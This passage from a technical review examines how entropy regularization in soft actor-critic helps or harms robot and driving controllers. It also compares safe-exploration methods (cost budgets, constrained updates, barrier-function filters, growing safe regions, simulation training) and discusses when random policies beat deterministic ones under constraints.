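The theorem describes the policy that exactly maximizes the entropy-regularized objective after learning has converged, so more data or better exploration would only bring the controller to the wrong policy sooner. The toy problem also shows that the error comes from the entropy term rather than the data, since a second value network, trained on the same experience without that term, correctly ranked the good half higher.

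A theorem about specially built problems doesn't show how often such traps occur. With a finite number of actions, the damage is limited because entropy lies between zero and the logarithm of that number. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to show that the best entropy-regularized policy is also approximately optimal for the ordinary problem. With n actions and temperature α, it loses at most α ln n/(1 − γ) of discounted reward. For four actions and γ = 0.99, that limit is about 28 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.14 at 0.001.

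This limit does not apply to the gates, because the entropy of a continuous action has no lower bound. But at low temperatures the gates can do much harm only if they require extreme precision. To offset a loss of 10 units of reward at a temperature of 1, one passage has to be about 22,000 times narrower than the other. At a temperature of 0.1 the ratio is about 10⁴³, which will never occur in a single decision by a physical machine.

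### Six simulated machines

Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC, at a fixed temperature of 0.2, with PPO on six simulated tasks, using five random seeds. SAC did worse on three of them:

- Vehicle: a car follows a curved track at high speed, with a physical model that includes slip.
- Quadrotor: a drone tracks a straight path by setting the speeds of its four rotors.
- Opencat: a four-legged robot with eight joints has to walk.

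SAC did better on Acrobot, where a two-link arm swings upright and balances; on Obstacle2D, where an agent has to get round a wall; and on Hopper, the one-legged robot that Massiani and colleagues also used. On the drone, SAC learned quickly when the software held two rotors at zero thrust and let the controller set only total thrust and pitch. With all four rotors to control, SAC failed every time, while PPO could still succeed.

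To see why the car failed, Zhang and colleagues plotted two values for every combination of steering and throttle at a moment when the car is about to leave the track. Both value networks had learned from the same stored experience. The plain value counts only the task reward, and it peaks in a small region where the car brakes and steers back towards the track. PPO learned this action. The soft value also counts future entropy. It is high across a broad region elsewhere, because the policy is very random in the states further off the track. SAC's Gaussian sat in the middle of that region, so the car kept moving forward and turned further away.

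SAC made a similar mistake with the drone. More thrust from the back rotor had a higher plain value, but SAC applied very little and the drone sank.

The failures are surprisingly large given how small the entropy reward is in these tasks. If each of the car's two actions runs from −1 to 1, as is usual, the entropy reward can't exceed 0.28 per step, whereas SAC's average return on this task was about −2,000. Entropy probably changed a few early decisions, after which the car's errors compounded. That fits what Zhang and colleagues say about critical states, where a small deviation leads to states the machine can't recover from.

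On the other three tasks the same distortion helped. In Obstacle2D the goal lies directly behind a wall. The agent earns reward for getting closer and 500 for arriving, and it loses 200 for hitting the wall. PPO settled in front of the wall and stopped trying routes around it as its action distribution narrowed. SAC's soft values drew it towards the ends of the wall. The hopping robot leaned forward at a stage of training when the plain value favoured more stable poses, and this risky lean led to better hopping later. These controllers could learn from a bad attempt and try again, but the car and the drone usually could not get back on the path after one.

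### Turning the entropy off where it misleads

If future entropy causes the failures, removing it in the critical states should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with SAC-AdaEnt, a variant that trains both a soft and a plain value network. At each state, it samples several actions and compares the two networks' values for them. If the values differ too much, the policy update uses the plain network's values. The table shows average returns with standard deviations; higher returns are better.

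| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

SAC-AdaEnt clearly improves the drone's performance. The car improves by less than the variation between runs, and the hopper's return falls slightly and becomes much less consistent. A similar change improved soft Q-learning, an older entropy-regularized algorithm, on all three tasks, although its drone still performed far worse than SAC's.

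Automatic temperature tuning does not reliably solve this problem. It helped the car but made the drone worse, and SAC with tuning never outperformed PPO on the tasks where SAC struggles. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes the tuning as holding the policy's entropy near one preset target in all situations. But a car needs a very narrow action distribution in the half second when it is about to leave the track and can tolerate a wide one the rest of the time, and a single temperature can't provide both.

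Zhang and colleagues present SAC-AdaEnt as a test of their explanation, not as a practical algorithm. Comparing the two sets of values properly requires good estimates across the whole action range, which is unrealistic for a machine with many joints. The comparison is also crude because it treats each set of values as a vector and measures the angle between them, so a large shared offset hides disagreement. If one network gives two actions values of −100 and −101 and the other gives −101 and −100, they rank the actions in opposite order, but their similarity is still 0.99995 out of 1.

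### Other reasons why SAC fails

PPO and SAC differ in much more than entropy, so a gap between them is weak evidence that entropy is the cause. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) offers a cleaner comparison between SAC and SACLite, a variant that removes future entropy from the critic's values but still rewards the actor for a wide distribution in the current state. The traps in the toy problem and the gates depend on future entropy, so SACLite shouldn't fall into them.

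SACLite did much better than SAC when a simulated robot arm had to push a box or pick one up, and about as well as SAC on four standard locomotion tasks, including the hopper. Six navigation tasks had a safety budget of one violation per 2,000 steps. By the end of training, SACLite met the budget on all six, but SAC still exceeded it on the two that involved pushing an object.

One of SAC's failures was a two-legged robot that learned to do the splits. It earned nothing for moving forward, but it didn't fall over, so the episode continued and it kept collecting the entropy reward. The temperature fell automatically, but the robot took a long time to unlearn the habit even after the entropy reward had become very small.

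Yu and colleagues also question whether future entropy is needed for robustness. They trained SAC and SACLite to cross an open square, then added an L-shaped obstacle. SACLite's average return was 9.68 and SAC's was 9.46. This one simple task tests whether a policy can get around a new obstacle. It doesn't test the margin beside the fenced cliff, which depends on future entropy.

Some of SAC's poor record on realistic robots has more ordinary causes. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) got SAC to match PPO on simulated walking tasks across seven legged robots, and to beat it on the humanoids, without changing the rewards. They limited each joint's commands to its real range of motion, started with a narrow action distribution, stopped treating an episode's time limit as a failure, and credited rewards over several steps at a time. Their starting temperature was 0.001, and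 they still list when entropy helps or hurts as an open question.

The limit on joint commands may matter for the same reason as the narrow strip in the toy problem. If the software accepts a range of commands ten times wider than the robot can use, only a tenth of that range is useful. Once the robot has fallen, every command is equally useless, so the policy can spread over the whole range. By the toy problem's arithmetic, the extra width adds 2.3α per joint to the entropy reward for lying on the floor. For 12 joints, that is 5.5 units per step at a temperature α of 0.2, but only 0.03 at 0.001.

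*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) also settled on a starting temperature of 0.001. With a high starting temperature and a loose cap on the spread of the policy's actions, excessive exploration sometimes made training unstable. With the lower temperature and a tighter cap, the paper's version of SAC learned to walk under frequent strong pushes that PPO struggled with, and its policies for copying human motion ran on a real humanoid. *FastDSAC* (2026) also uses entropy-regularized training, but adjusts how the policy distributes its randomness. It reports strong results on simulated humanoid tasks that require precision, such as inserting an object and keeping balance. SAC can therefore control demanding machines, provided the designer keeps the entropy reward small or directs it carefully.

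### Entropy in simulated driving

Few studies vary the entropy setting of a driving controller and then test it in different traffic. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain*, Polovina (2025) trained SAC on a simulated four-lane motorway with 20 other vehicles, then tested it with 10 to 130 vehicles, first on the same road and then on a two-lane road with aggressive drivers. The table gives the range of crash rates over the four traffic levels.

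| Temperature | Four lanes, ordinary drivers | Two lanes, aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12–22% | 64–71% |
| 0.05 | 2–4% | 4–16% |
| 0.2 | 0–2% | 10–16% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0–4% |
| Automatic | 0–2% | 0–3% |

Higher entropy is associated with fewer crashes here, especially in the harder traffic. According to the thesis's text, the controller with a temperature of 0.001 hardly ever crashed on the first road, but the thesis's table contradicts this.

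The result is weaker evidence for a protective effect than it appears. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, and the low-temperature controller was still improving slowly, so it may simply have learned less. Polovina also averaged the actions of five separately trained models at every step. The crash rates therefore describe the combined models rather than any single controller that SAC produced, and averaging removes much of the randomness that the study was meant to examine.

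Another bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Ortal, 2023), used CARLA, a more realistic city simulator, to compare entropy targets of 0.5 and 0.6, with one training seed each and ten test drives on each of three maps. The controller with the lower target did better on the map used for training, while the one with the higher target did better on one new map and about equally well on the other. Neither controller had finished learning, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

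In *SoftCTRL*, Huynh and Nguyen (2024) ran a larger test using recordings of real traffic in Palo Alto. They ran each controller with three seeds on 100 unseen 25-second scenes, and counted a failure if it collided or strayed more than four metres from the recorded route. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the controller.

A controller that imitated human drivers had 34 failures. Plain SAC had 48. It swerved and braked abruptly, which Huynh and Nguyen blame on the entropy term. PPO did worse than SAC, with 154 failures, so SAC's disadvantage on the car and drone tasks doesn't extend to driving in general. The best controller, with 28 failures, combined the entropy reward with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy.

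Huynh and Nguyen then held that penalty fixed and varied the weight on entropy. With no entropy reward, training failed to converge. A weight of 0.7 worked well, and weights of 4 and 7 led to about as many failures or fewer. The higher weights may not have increased failures because even they were modest compared with the task reward, which subtracted 20 units for each time step in a collision, or because the penalty discouraged the controller from acting very differently from a human, wherever it was. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

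### When more room means more safety

The entropy reward favors states with the most room for random actions. On the fenced grid, those states are far from the cliff, but in the toy problem the failed state has the most room. Whether the reward protects a machine therefore depends partly on what happens after it fails.

If failure ends the episode, the controller loses its future entropy reward. But if the simulation continues after a car spins off the track, the controller can still turn the wheels at random and earn entropy reward at every step.

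The penalty for failure also has to be large enough relative to the temperature. The pendulum that Massiani and colleagues trained lost 90 units for falling. In the toy problem, failure earns only 2 units less than success, which is too small a difference at a temperature of 1. Only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, which fits the finding in *Soft Actor-Critic* that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning for each task.

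The penalty must be larger when the range of correct actions is narrower. Suppose success requires every motor command to lie within a fraction f of its range, while a failed machine can use the full range. For a machine with d motors, one step of free choice then earns αd ln(1/f) more reward for randomness than one step of precise control. The table gives this amount in multiples of the temperature. The controller prefers success only if failure reduces task reward by more than this amount per step.

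| Correct share of each motor's range | 1 motor | 4 motors | 12 motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.7 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| One tenth | 2.3 | 9.2 | 28 |
| One hundredth | 4.6 | 18 | 55 |

If a drone can fly only by keeping each of its four rotors within a tenth of its range, failing must lower its task reward by at least 9.2α per step for flying to score higher. That is four times the loss needed for a machine with one motor. This may be why SAC worked on the simplified drone but not on the realistic one, although flying with four independent rotors is also harder in other ways.

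Theory from language model training suggests the same problem. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proves a bound on the error that an entropy reward introduces. The bound grows as the number of possible actions increases and as good actions become rarer. In a test with 100,000 actions, the entropy reward helped when 10 or 15 were optimal, but not when fewer than 5 were.

Ending the episode as soon as the machine fails is a precaution that can encourage failure if the policy's entropy is negative, as it often is for precise continuous control. A robot with 12 motors, an average entropy of −12 and a temperature of 0.2 loses 2.4 units of reward per step merely by staying upright. With γ = 0.99, this adds up to 240 units over an endless episode, so a penalty of 200 for falling would not offset it. Yu and colleagues suggest subtracting the running average of the entropy reward, so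 that on average it neither rewards nor penalizes the controller for continuing.

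## How a controller can try new actions without causing accidents

A learning controller has to vary its actions because it only observes the results of actions it takes. If a car always steers straight in some situation, its data don't show what steering one degree left would have done. An entropy reward encourages variation, and a designer can also add random noise to the commands during training and remove it afterwards. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) reports that SAC trained on a simulated one-legged hopper had an average return of 2,434 with added noise and 1,661 without it. On a two-legged walker, the noise made almost no difference because the reward already guided the controller well.

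A bad random action that would only waste some computing time in simulation can break a part or hit someone on a real machine. Early in training, the controller hasn't yet learned which actions are dangerous.

### Shaking and wandering

The standard method draws new noise at every step, independently of the last. The machine's inertia averages out most of this noise, which keeps the machine near its intended path but also limits how much it explores, and the motors still receive every abrupt change. Raffin and colleagues tried independent noise on a robot neck moved by four tendons, with 30 commands a second and a cap on the force in each tendon. They had to stop early because the rapid changes were damaging the tendons, which would have snapped from friction against their bearings.

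Generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE) makes the noise a function of the state. The command is μ(s) + θz(s), where μ(s) is the policy's output without noise, z(s) is a list of features that the policy network computes from the state, and θ is a set of random numbers that the software redraws every n steps. Between redraws, the same state always gets the same command, so the noise changes only as fast as the robot moves. With n = 1, the noise is independent at each step. On the hopper, n = 8 raised the return to 2,646 and cut a measure of step-to-step change in the commands by a third. The neck then learned on the real hardware in two hours, with average errors below 3 millimetres and 3 degrees. A four-legged robot and a model car also learned without a simulator.

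A controller can also explore using noise that drifts. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) compared independent ("white") noise with "pink" noise, whose successive values are correlated, and "red" noise, whose successive values are more strongly correlated. All three have the same policy entropy. When noise alone drove a simulated arm for 50 steps, the gripper got an average of 24.5 centimetres from its starting point with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red. The commands were also about 19 times less jerky with red noise than with white.

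Smooth noise is easier on the motors, but it isn't necessarily safer for people or objects nearby. It moves the gripper two and a half times as far as uncorrelated noise does, and López and Cruz note that strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the limits of its workspace. A robot that shakes in place may therefore be less dangerous to a person beside it.

López and Cruz also compared types of noise in 6,000 training runs on four simulated manipulation tasks. Commands were 47% less jerky with pink noise than with white, 56% less with gSDE and 68% less with red. Pink and red noise sped up learning on average, though most of the gain came from the simplest task, and no type of noise significantly improved final success. gSDE learned more slowly than white noise, which seems to contradict Raffin and colleagues. One likely reason is that López and Cruz redrew gSDE's random numbers only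 once per episode, and Raffin and colleagues had warned that long intervals between redraws restrict exploration.

The choice of noise late in training had no measurable effect on learning, so a designer can choose it for smoothness alone. But none of these methods includes information about where the hazards are, so a separate safeguard has to provide it.

### A price that rises with the damage

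The least strict safeguard charges the controller for unsafe behaviour and adjusts the charge. The designer supplies a cost signal and a budget d, and training maximizes J − λ(J_c − d), where J is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost and λ a weight called the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a small step size. If the controller exceeds its budget, the price of cost goes up, and if it stays below, the price comes down.

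This method requires no model of the machine, but it doesn't guarantee safety during learning. The cost signal usually stays at zero until something unsafe happens, so the controller learns which situations are dangerous by entering them. The penalty weight λ also adjusts slowly. Suppose λ starts at 0, its step size η is 0.01, the cost is 10 units over the limit, and the controller benefits from caution only when λ reaches 1. The controller then exceeds the limit for ten updates. Once the cost falls, λ also falls gradually, so the controller is overcautious for a while, and then the cycle can repeat.

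In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) reduce the lag by adding a temporary penalty proportional to how far the cost exceeds its limit. The penalty is smaller where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy, to avoid overshooting, and it disappears once the controller is within the limit. They tested the method on nine simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode. By the end of training, CSPO was within the limit on all nine tasks. PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier exceeded it on four, three of them by less than two units.

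The results during training look worse. On PointGoal, where a simple robot has to reach goals without entering hazardous areas, the ordinary method was over budget in about 112 of 500 training epochs and took 7.1 epochs on average to recover. CSPO was over budget in 66 epochs and took 3.1 on average to recover. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so even CSPO spent about 60,000 steps over budget in an average recovery. On another task, PointButton, CSPO recovered faster than the ordinary method but was over budget in more epochs (104 versus 83).

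### Limiting each change to the policy

A stricter approach restricts the updates. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm, looks for the best new policy that is close to the current one and is estimated to keep harm within the allowed limit. A safe controller should stay safe if it changes only slightly and in a direction that doesn't increase harm. The method therefore needs a safe controller to start from and good estimates of how each change will affect harm.

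The method that Mestres and colleagues used for their humanoid and drone follows the same idea. Let V be the expected cost minus the budget, so that V ≤ 0 is safe. The algorithm picks the change in the policy's parameters, ξ, that is closest to the one that would improve reward fastest, subject to

aV + ∇V·ξ + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where a and b are positive constants and ∇V is the direction in which cost rises fastest. Far inside the budget, aV is very negative and leaves room for changes that raise the cost somewhat. At the edge of the budget V is zero, and only changes that lower the cost satisfy the condition.

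Mestres and colleagues prove that a controller that starts within its budget will, with high probability, exceed it by at most a small amount during training. That amount depends on errors in the estimates. For a network with 100,000 parameters, assuming that no component of an episode's cost-gradient estimate exceeds 1, their formula requires nearly 500 million episodes per update to keep the sampling error within 0.1 over 1,000 updates with 99% confidence. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet this condition and that training was safer in practice than the theorem guarantees.

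An update can also fail because the direction that increases reward conflicts with the direction that improves safety. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, remove from each direction the part that opposes the other and combine what is left. They prove that every such update increases reward and reduces a learned measure of risk if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. Because this guarantees only improvement, a controller can still be dangerous even if it improves at every step.

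The researchers tested the method, called CCPO, on a simulated car braking for an obstacle. After 1,600 updates, the car stopped in time from all 15 starting states, at a cost 1.05% above the optimum. With CPO, the car also stopped every time, but the cost was 39% above the optimum. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier failed from at least one starting state.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

Budgets constrain averages. A filter, or shield, checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces it if it is unsafe. A common test uses a barrier function h, which is zero or negative in safe states. In the form that Chu, Bai and colleagues (2024) give in *Enhanced Safety in Autonomous Driving*, the next state must satisfy

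h(next) ≤ (1 − κ)h(now),

with κ between 0 and 1. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall and h is minus the distance to it. The distance may then shrink by at most a fraction κ per step. With κ = 0.1 and ten steps a second, the drone may fly at 2 metres a second when it is 2 metres away and at half a metre a second when it is half a metre away. It can keep getting closer but never arrives.

*CBF-RL* (2025) describes the usual filter, which solves a small optimization problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. This changes the shape of the action distribution. Suppose the drone is 1 metre from the wall, where the speed limit is 1 metre a second, and the policy draws its speed from a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The filter reduces the 31% of draws that exceed the limit to exactly 1 metre a second and leaves the other 69% unchanged.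 The drone still acts at random, but only among permitted speeds.

The fastest permitted speed is now by far the most common single command, and it leaves no margin if the filter's model of the drone is slightly wrong. The designer could instead redraw until a permitted speed comes up, which spreads the 31% over the whole permitted range. With a finite set of actions, the designer can do the same by setting the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scaling up the rest. In each case, the entropy of the original policy no longer measures the randomness of the commands the motors receive.

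The hard part is choosing h. In the earlier example, a car is 20 metres behind a stationary lorry but needs 25 metres to stop from its speed of 20 metres a second. A barrier based on distance alone permits this state, because 20 metres a second is within the limit at that distance. A tenth of a second later, the car is about 18 metres away and the limit is 18 metres a second, but full braking has only slowed it to 19.2, so no permitted action is left. If h is instead the stopping distance minus the actual distance, full braking never makes h worse, so the filter always has a safe command available as long as the brakes perform as assumed.

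A filter needs further assumptions when there are other road users. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter for junctions with poor visibility. It assumes that a car is approaching at top speed just beyond the visible part of each crossing lane. It also assumes that the cars it can see are accelerating towards the junction, and allows for measurement errors of up to three standard deviations. The filter passes a command only if, after one more step under these assumptions, the controlled car could still stop before the junction or clear it in time. Otherwise it switches to an emergency manoeuvre.

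None of Kamran and colleagues' controllers had a collision during training or evaluation in the simulator. That is a much stronger result than any budget method offers, but it depends on assuming that measurement errors stay within three standard deviations and that other drivers stay below a set top speed. Both assumptions can fail, and widening them makes the car hesitate more. The researchers penalized the controller whenever the filter intervened, and their best controller needed 83% fewer interventions than a rule-based one, with slightly longer crossing times.

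When no one can write down h, a network can learn it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes such a filter for robots in a competitive game. It searches for a nearby action that a learned safety critic rates as safe, and if it finds none, it switches to a learned fallback policy. The filter can therefore allow an unsafe action if the critic wrongly rates it as safe.

The 2025 and 2026 papers disagree about whether to keep the filter after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* treats keeping it as essential, because the policy has learned to work with it and avoid needless corrections. *CBF-RL* warns that a policy trained behind a filter may never learn the constraint itself, and that a strict filter can keep a humanoid from discovering efficient movements. It reports using a filter during training and then having a humanoid climb stairs without one. Removing the filter also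 removes its guarantee, leaving only test results as evidence of safety.

### Growing a safe region

The most cautious approach starts from a region where a known controller is safe and enlarges it as data come in. Suppose an engineer knows only that a car's brakes can slow it by at least 4 metres per second squared on a new surface. At 20 metres per second, the car must then stay at least 50 metres behind any obstacle. Gentle tests inside that region might show that the brakes can slow it by at least 6 metres per second squared. The required distance then falls to about 33 metres, and the car may explore states that were previously off limits. If the initial region is right and each extension is sound, the car can learn without leaving the safe region. The approach fails if an extension is based on a wrong estimate.

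For complicated machines, the estimate comes from a neural network. Feasible region iteration (FRI), one of the methods Hao and colleagues tested, gives each state a value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, or zero if the state never leads to one. With γ = 0.99, a state that leads to a violation after 500 steps gets 0.007, which a network with ordinary errors can't distinguish from zero. Designers therefore accept every state whose value is below a small threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would accept states that are certain to lead to a violation after 230 steps.

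Hao and colleagues used a related measure in CCPO and compared its boundary with the true one in the braking problem. The two agreed over most of the range. The largest errors were in states the car had rarely visited, which is also where an accurate boundary matters most for a method that expands outward.

### Violation rates on a common benchmark

Hao and colleagues compared these approaches on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, each with a different robot. The table shows the episode violation rate over the last tenth of training, averaged over five runs.

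| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 46.5% | 48.5% | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| CPO | 50.2% | 46.9% | 4.8% | 26.1% |
| FRI | 4.8% | 6.6% | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| CCPO | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

In the experiments, the methods' safety did not follow their order of strictness in theory. FRI was among the safest methods on PointGoal but by far the most dangerous on RacecarGoal, where it also earned the highest reward. A plausible explanation is that its learned region was too large and the controller made full use of it. CCPO, the paper's own method, did best overall, but on RacecarGoal it earned about half as much reward as FRI.

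The first two rows show that meeting a cost budget guarantees little about individual episodes. Belouadah and colleagues found that PPO with a Lagrange multiplier finished PointGoal with an average cost of 22, below the budget of 25. Hao and colleagues report a violation rate of almost 50% for the same kind of method on the same task. The set-ups may differ, but the results are compatible because a budget of 25 units per episode permits small violations in every episode.

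All of these rates cover only the end of training, so they would be the same even if the controller had crashed thousands of times earlier.

### Less randomness when the scene is unclear

The safeguards so far constrain actions or average costs. A controller can also explore less when its uncertainty about the scene is high. Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an SAC driving controller in the CARLA simulator, partly in fog and heavy rain at night. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty from noisy or ambiguous observations and epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among several critics. When the combined uncertainty rises, an "entropy gate" lowers the weight on entropy, and the car drives more predictably.

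Uddin and colleagues' full system had 0.006 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.008 without the gate. Over 1,000 kilometres that would be six collisions instead of eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Changing the gate's main setting within the tested range changed the collision rate by up to 0.001. They also compared the full system with four earlier ones (ST-P3, ThinkTwice, TransFuser and RaSc) and report a reward 45% higher than RaSc's, but that comparison reflects all their changes together, including a new reward and a new way of representing the scene.

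Disagreement among critics usually means that the controller lacks experience, so the gate tends to reduce exploration where experience is scarcest. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid crashes during training, but it may leave the controller with little experience of the situations it handles worst.

Calling on an expert avoids this problem, because the controller still collects data in unfamiliar scenes. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights by controlling only the car's acceleration. The expert, available only in training, was CARLA's own rule-based driver, which knows the position of every vehicle. It took over for up to five steps when either kind of uncertainty was high compared with recent values.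 The controller then had to act without help for at least five steps.

The baseline was the same learning algorithm, IQN, without advice. The table gives success rates at junctions the controller had not seen in training. Percentages in the first column are the share of training steps in which advice was available.

| Training | Traffic at 75% of maximum | Maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IQN, no advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
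| Advice for single steps, 50% | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Advice for five steps, 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Advice for five steps, 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Advice helped only when it lasted long enough to show a whole manoeuvre, and too much of it made the controller perform worse, probably because the controller came to depend on it. The gains are modest compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of about three to seven percentage points for these two methods), and the study used only three training seeds. Even the best controller failed at more than a quarter of the junctions in the lighter traffic, though failures include running out of time as well as colliding and leaving the road. Abouelazm and colleagues present the method as a way to make exploration safer, but these figures measure the finished controller and don't show how often it crashed while learning.

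### Training in simulation, then moving to hardware

Recent work on physical robots mostly avoids dangerous exploration by exploring only in simulation. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid and drone entirely in simulators, then ran the finished policies on hardware without further training. A violation during training therefore meant that a simulated robot fell over or hit a simulated obstacle.

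For walking, they required the humanoid to keep its hips at least 67 centimetres above the ground, its lean within set limits, and its centre of pressure within its footprint. Their method broke these rules in far fewer training episodes than plain PPO and ended with comparable reward. In a squatting task, it also had fewer violations than CPO and than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as their method when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied widely between tasks, and they knew of no way to choose it in advance. On the drone, raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable.

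The hardware evidence is more limited. The real drone avoided obstacles, including two that approached it, and stayed inside its arena. This shows that the policy can work outside the simulator, but measuring a small failure probability takes many more flights. Even 100 independent flights without a collision would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true collision rate is below about 3% per flight.

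## Control problems whose best solution is random

A designer can switch off exploration noise once training ends, and in most problems the finished controller loses nothing by acting deterministically. If it observes the full state and only has to maximize expected reward, a random choice between two actions earns an average of their values, which can't exceed the larger one. Taking the best action in every state is therefore at least as good as any random policy, although choosing randomly among actions tied for best does no harm.

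The argument fails when something besides the expected reward of each action matters. A random policy can be better than every deterministic one if there is a limit on average cost, if the controller has no memory and can't tell two situations apart, if an opponent anticipates the controller's moves, or if the designer doesn't fully trust the reward function.

### A budget on expected cost

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, while the slow route has a reward of 4 and no cost. The expected cost per trip must not exceed 0.2. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected cost is p and its expected reward is 4 + 6p. The best choice is p = 0.2, which gives an expected reward of 5.2. The only deterministic policy within the limit is to always take the slow route, which gives a reward of 4.

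Penalizing the robot for cost doesn't produce this mixture. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the fast route is worth 10 − λ, so the robot always takes it when λ is below 6 and never takes it when λ is above 6. At exactly 6 the two routes are equally good, and the penalty doesn't make the robot take the fast one a fifth of the time.

The best policy in a constrained Markov decision process usually needs very little randomness. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that the optimal policy for a remote monitoring problem randomly mixes at most two deterministic policies. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a more general result that, with W constraints, some optimal policy picks at random, once at the start, from W + 1 deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next in a single state. A robot with one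 constraint and a thousand states therefore has to randomize in only one of those states, whereas a Gaussian policy adds noise to every command.

Sometimes the randomness can come from the environment instead of the controller. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that a deterministic optimal policy exists in a class of problems where no single next state has a positive probability. Roughly speaking, the controller can use chance variation in the state in place of a coin flip. If the robot takes the fast route whenever the last digit of its temperature reading is 0 or 1, and all ten digits are equally likely, it meets the budget with a deterministic rule. This rule is no safer than the random policy, because the robot takes the fast route just as often.

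*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) objects to random policies because nobody wants a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) notes that real applications often demand deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. But random policies are much easier to compute. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the best one efficiently because a random policy can give each choice any probability. A deterministic policy has to fit whole choices into the budget, like items into a knapsack. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. McMahan's algorithm gets as close to the best deterministic policy as the designer likes,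 in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### What an average budget leaves out

If one unit of cost stands for a 1% chance of hitting someone, a robot following the mixed policy hits someone on 0.2% of trips on average. The average is lower than 1% only because the robot often takes another route. Anyone on the fast route still faces the full 1% risk each time the robot comes past.

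An average budget makes more sense for quantities that add up over many trips, such as energy use or wear. Even then, the operator may not need randomness. Over 1,000 trips, the random policy takes the fast route about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 13. Scheduling the fast route for every fifth trip gives exactly 200.

Randomness loses its advantage if the budget has to hold at every point in the trip. Once the robot has drawn the fast route, its expected cost is 1, five times the budget. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) imposes the limit on every history the policy can reach and proves that some optimal policy is then deterministic. The proof splits a random choice into its possible outcomes. Each outcome has to meet the limit by itself, so the controller can pick the one with the highest reward. The delivery robot would always take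 the slow route.

A limit on average cost can also allow very large costs in individual episodes. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a problem in which chance alone produces a cost of B/(2δ) with probability δ, where B is the budget. This uses half the budget on average, and the best policy uses the other half by adding a cost of B half of the time. With B = 10 and δ = 0.01, the expected cost is exactly 10, but one episode in 200 costs 510. The worst case grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

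A chance constraint limits how often such episodes happen. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write it as

P(Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where d is the most that an episode may cost and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. This doesn't rule out mixed policies. If d is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the delivery robot's best policy is still to take the fast route one time in five.

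Chance constraints are harder to work with because the probability depends on the whole episode. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, can do one unit of damage at each, and has a limit of one unit in total. One policy does damage only at the first junction and another only at the second, so neither ever exceeds the limit. If the robot tosses a coin at each junction to choose between the policies, its expected damage is still one unit, but it does two units a quarter of the time. Tossing the coin once and following the chosen policy at both junctions gives the same expected damage without ever exceeding the limit.

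Lu and Yi deal with this by tracking the remaining budget. They compute the probability of running out for each combination of state, remaining budget and time, rounding costs up and the budget down to be cautious. Their method for learning a deterministic policy assumes that a planner can solve the resulting optimization problem, which may take a very long time.

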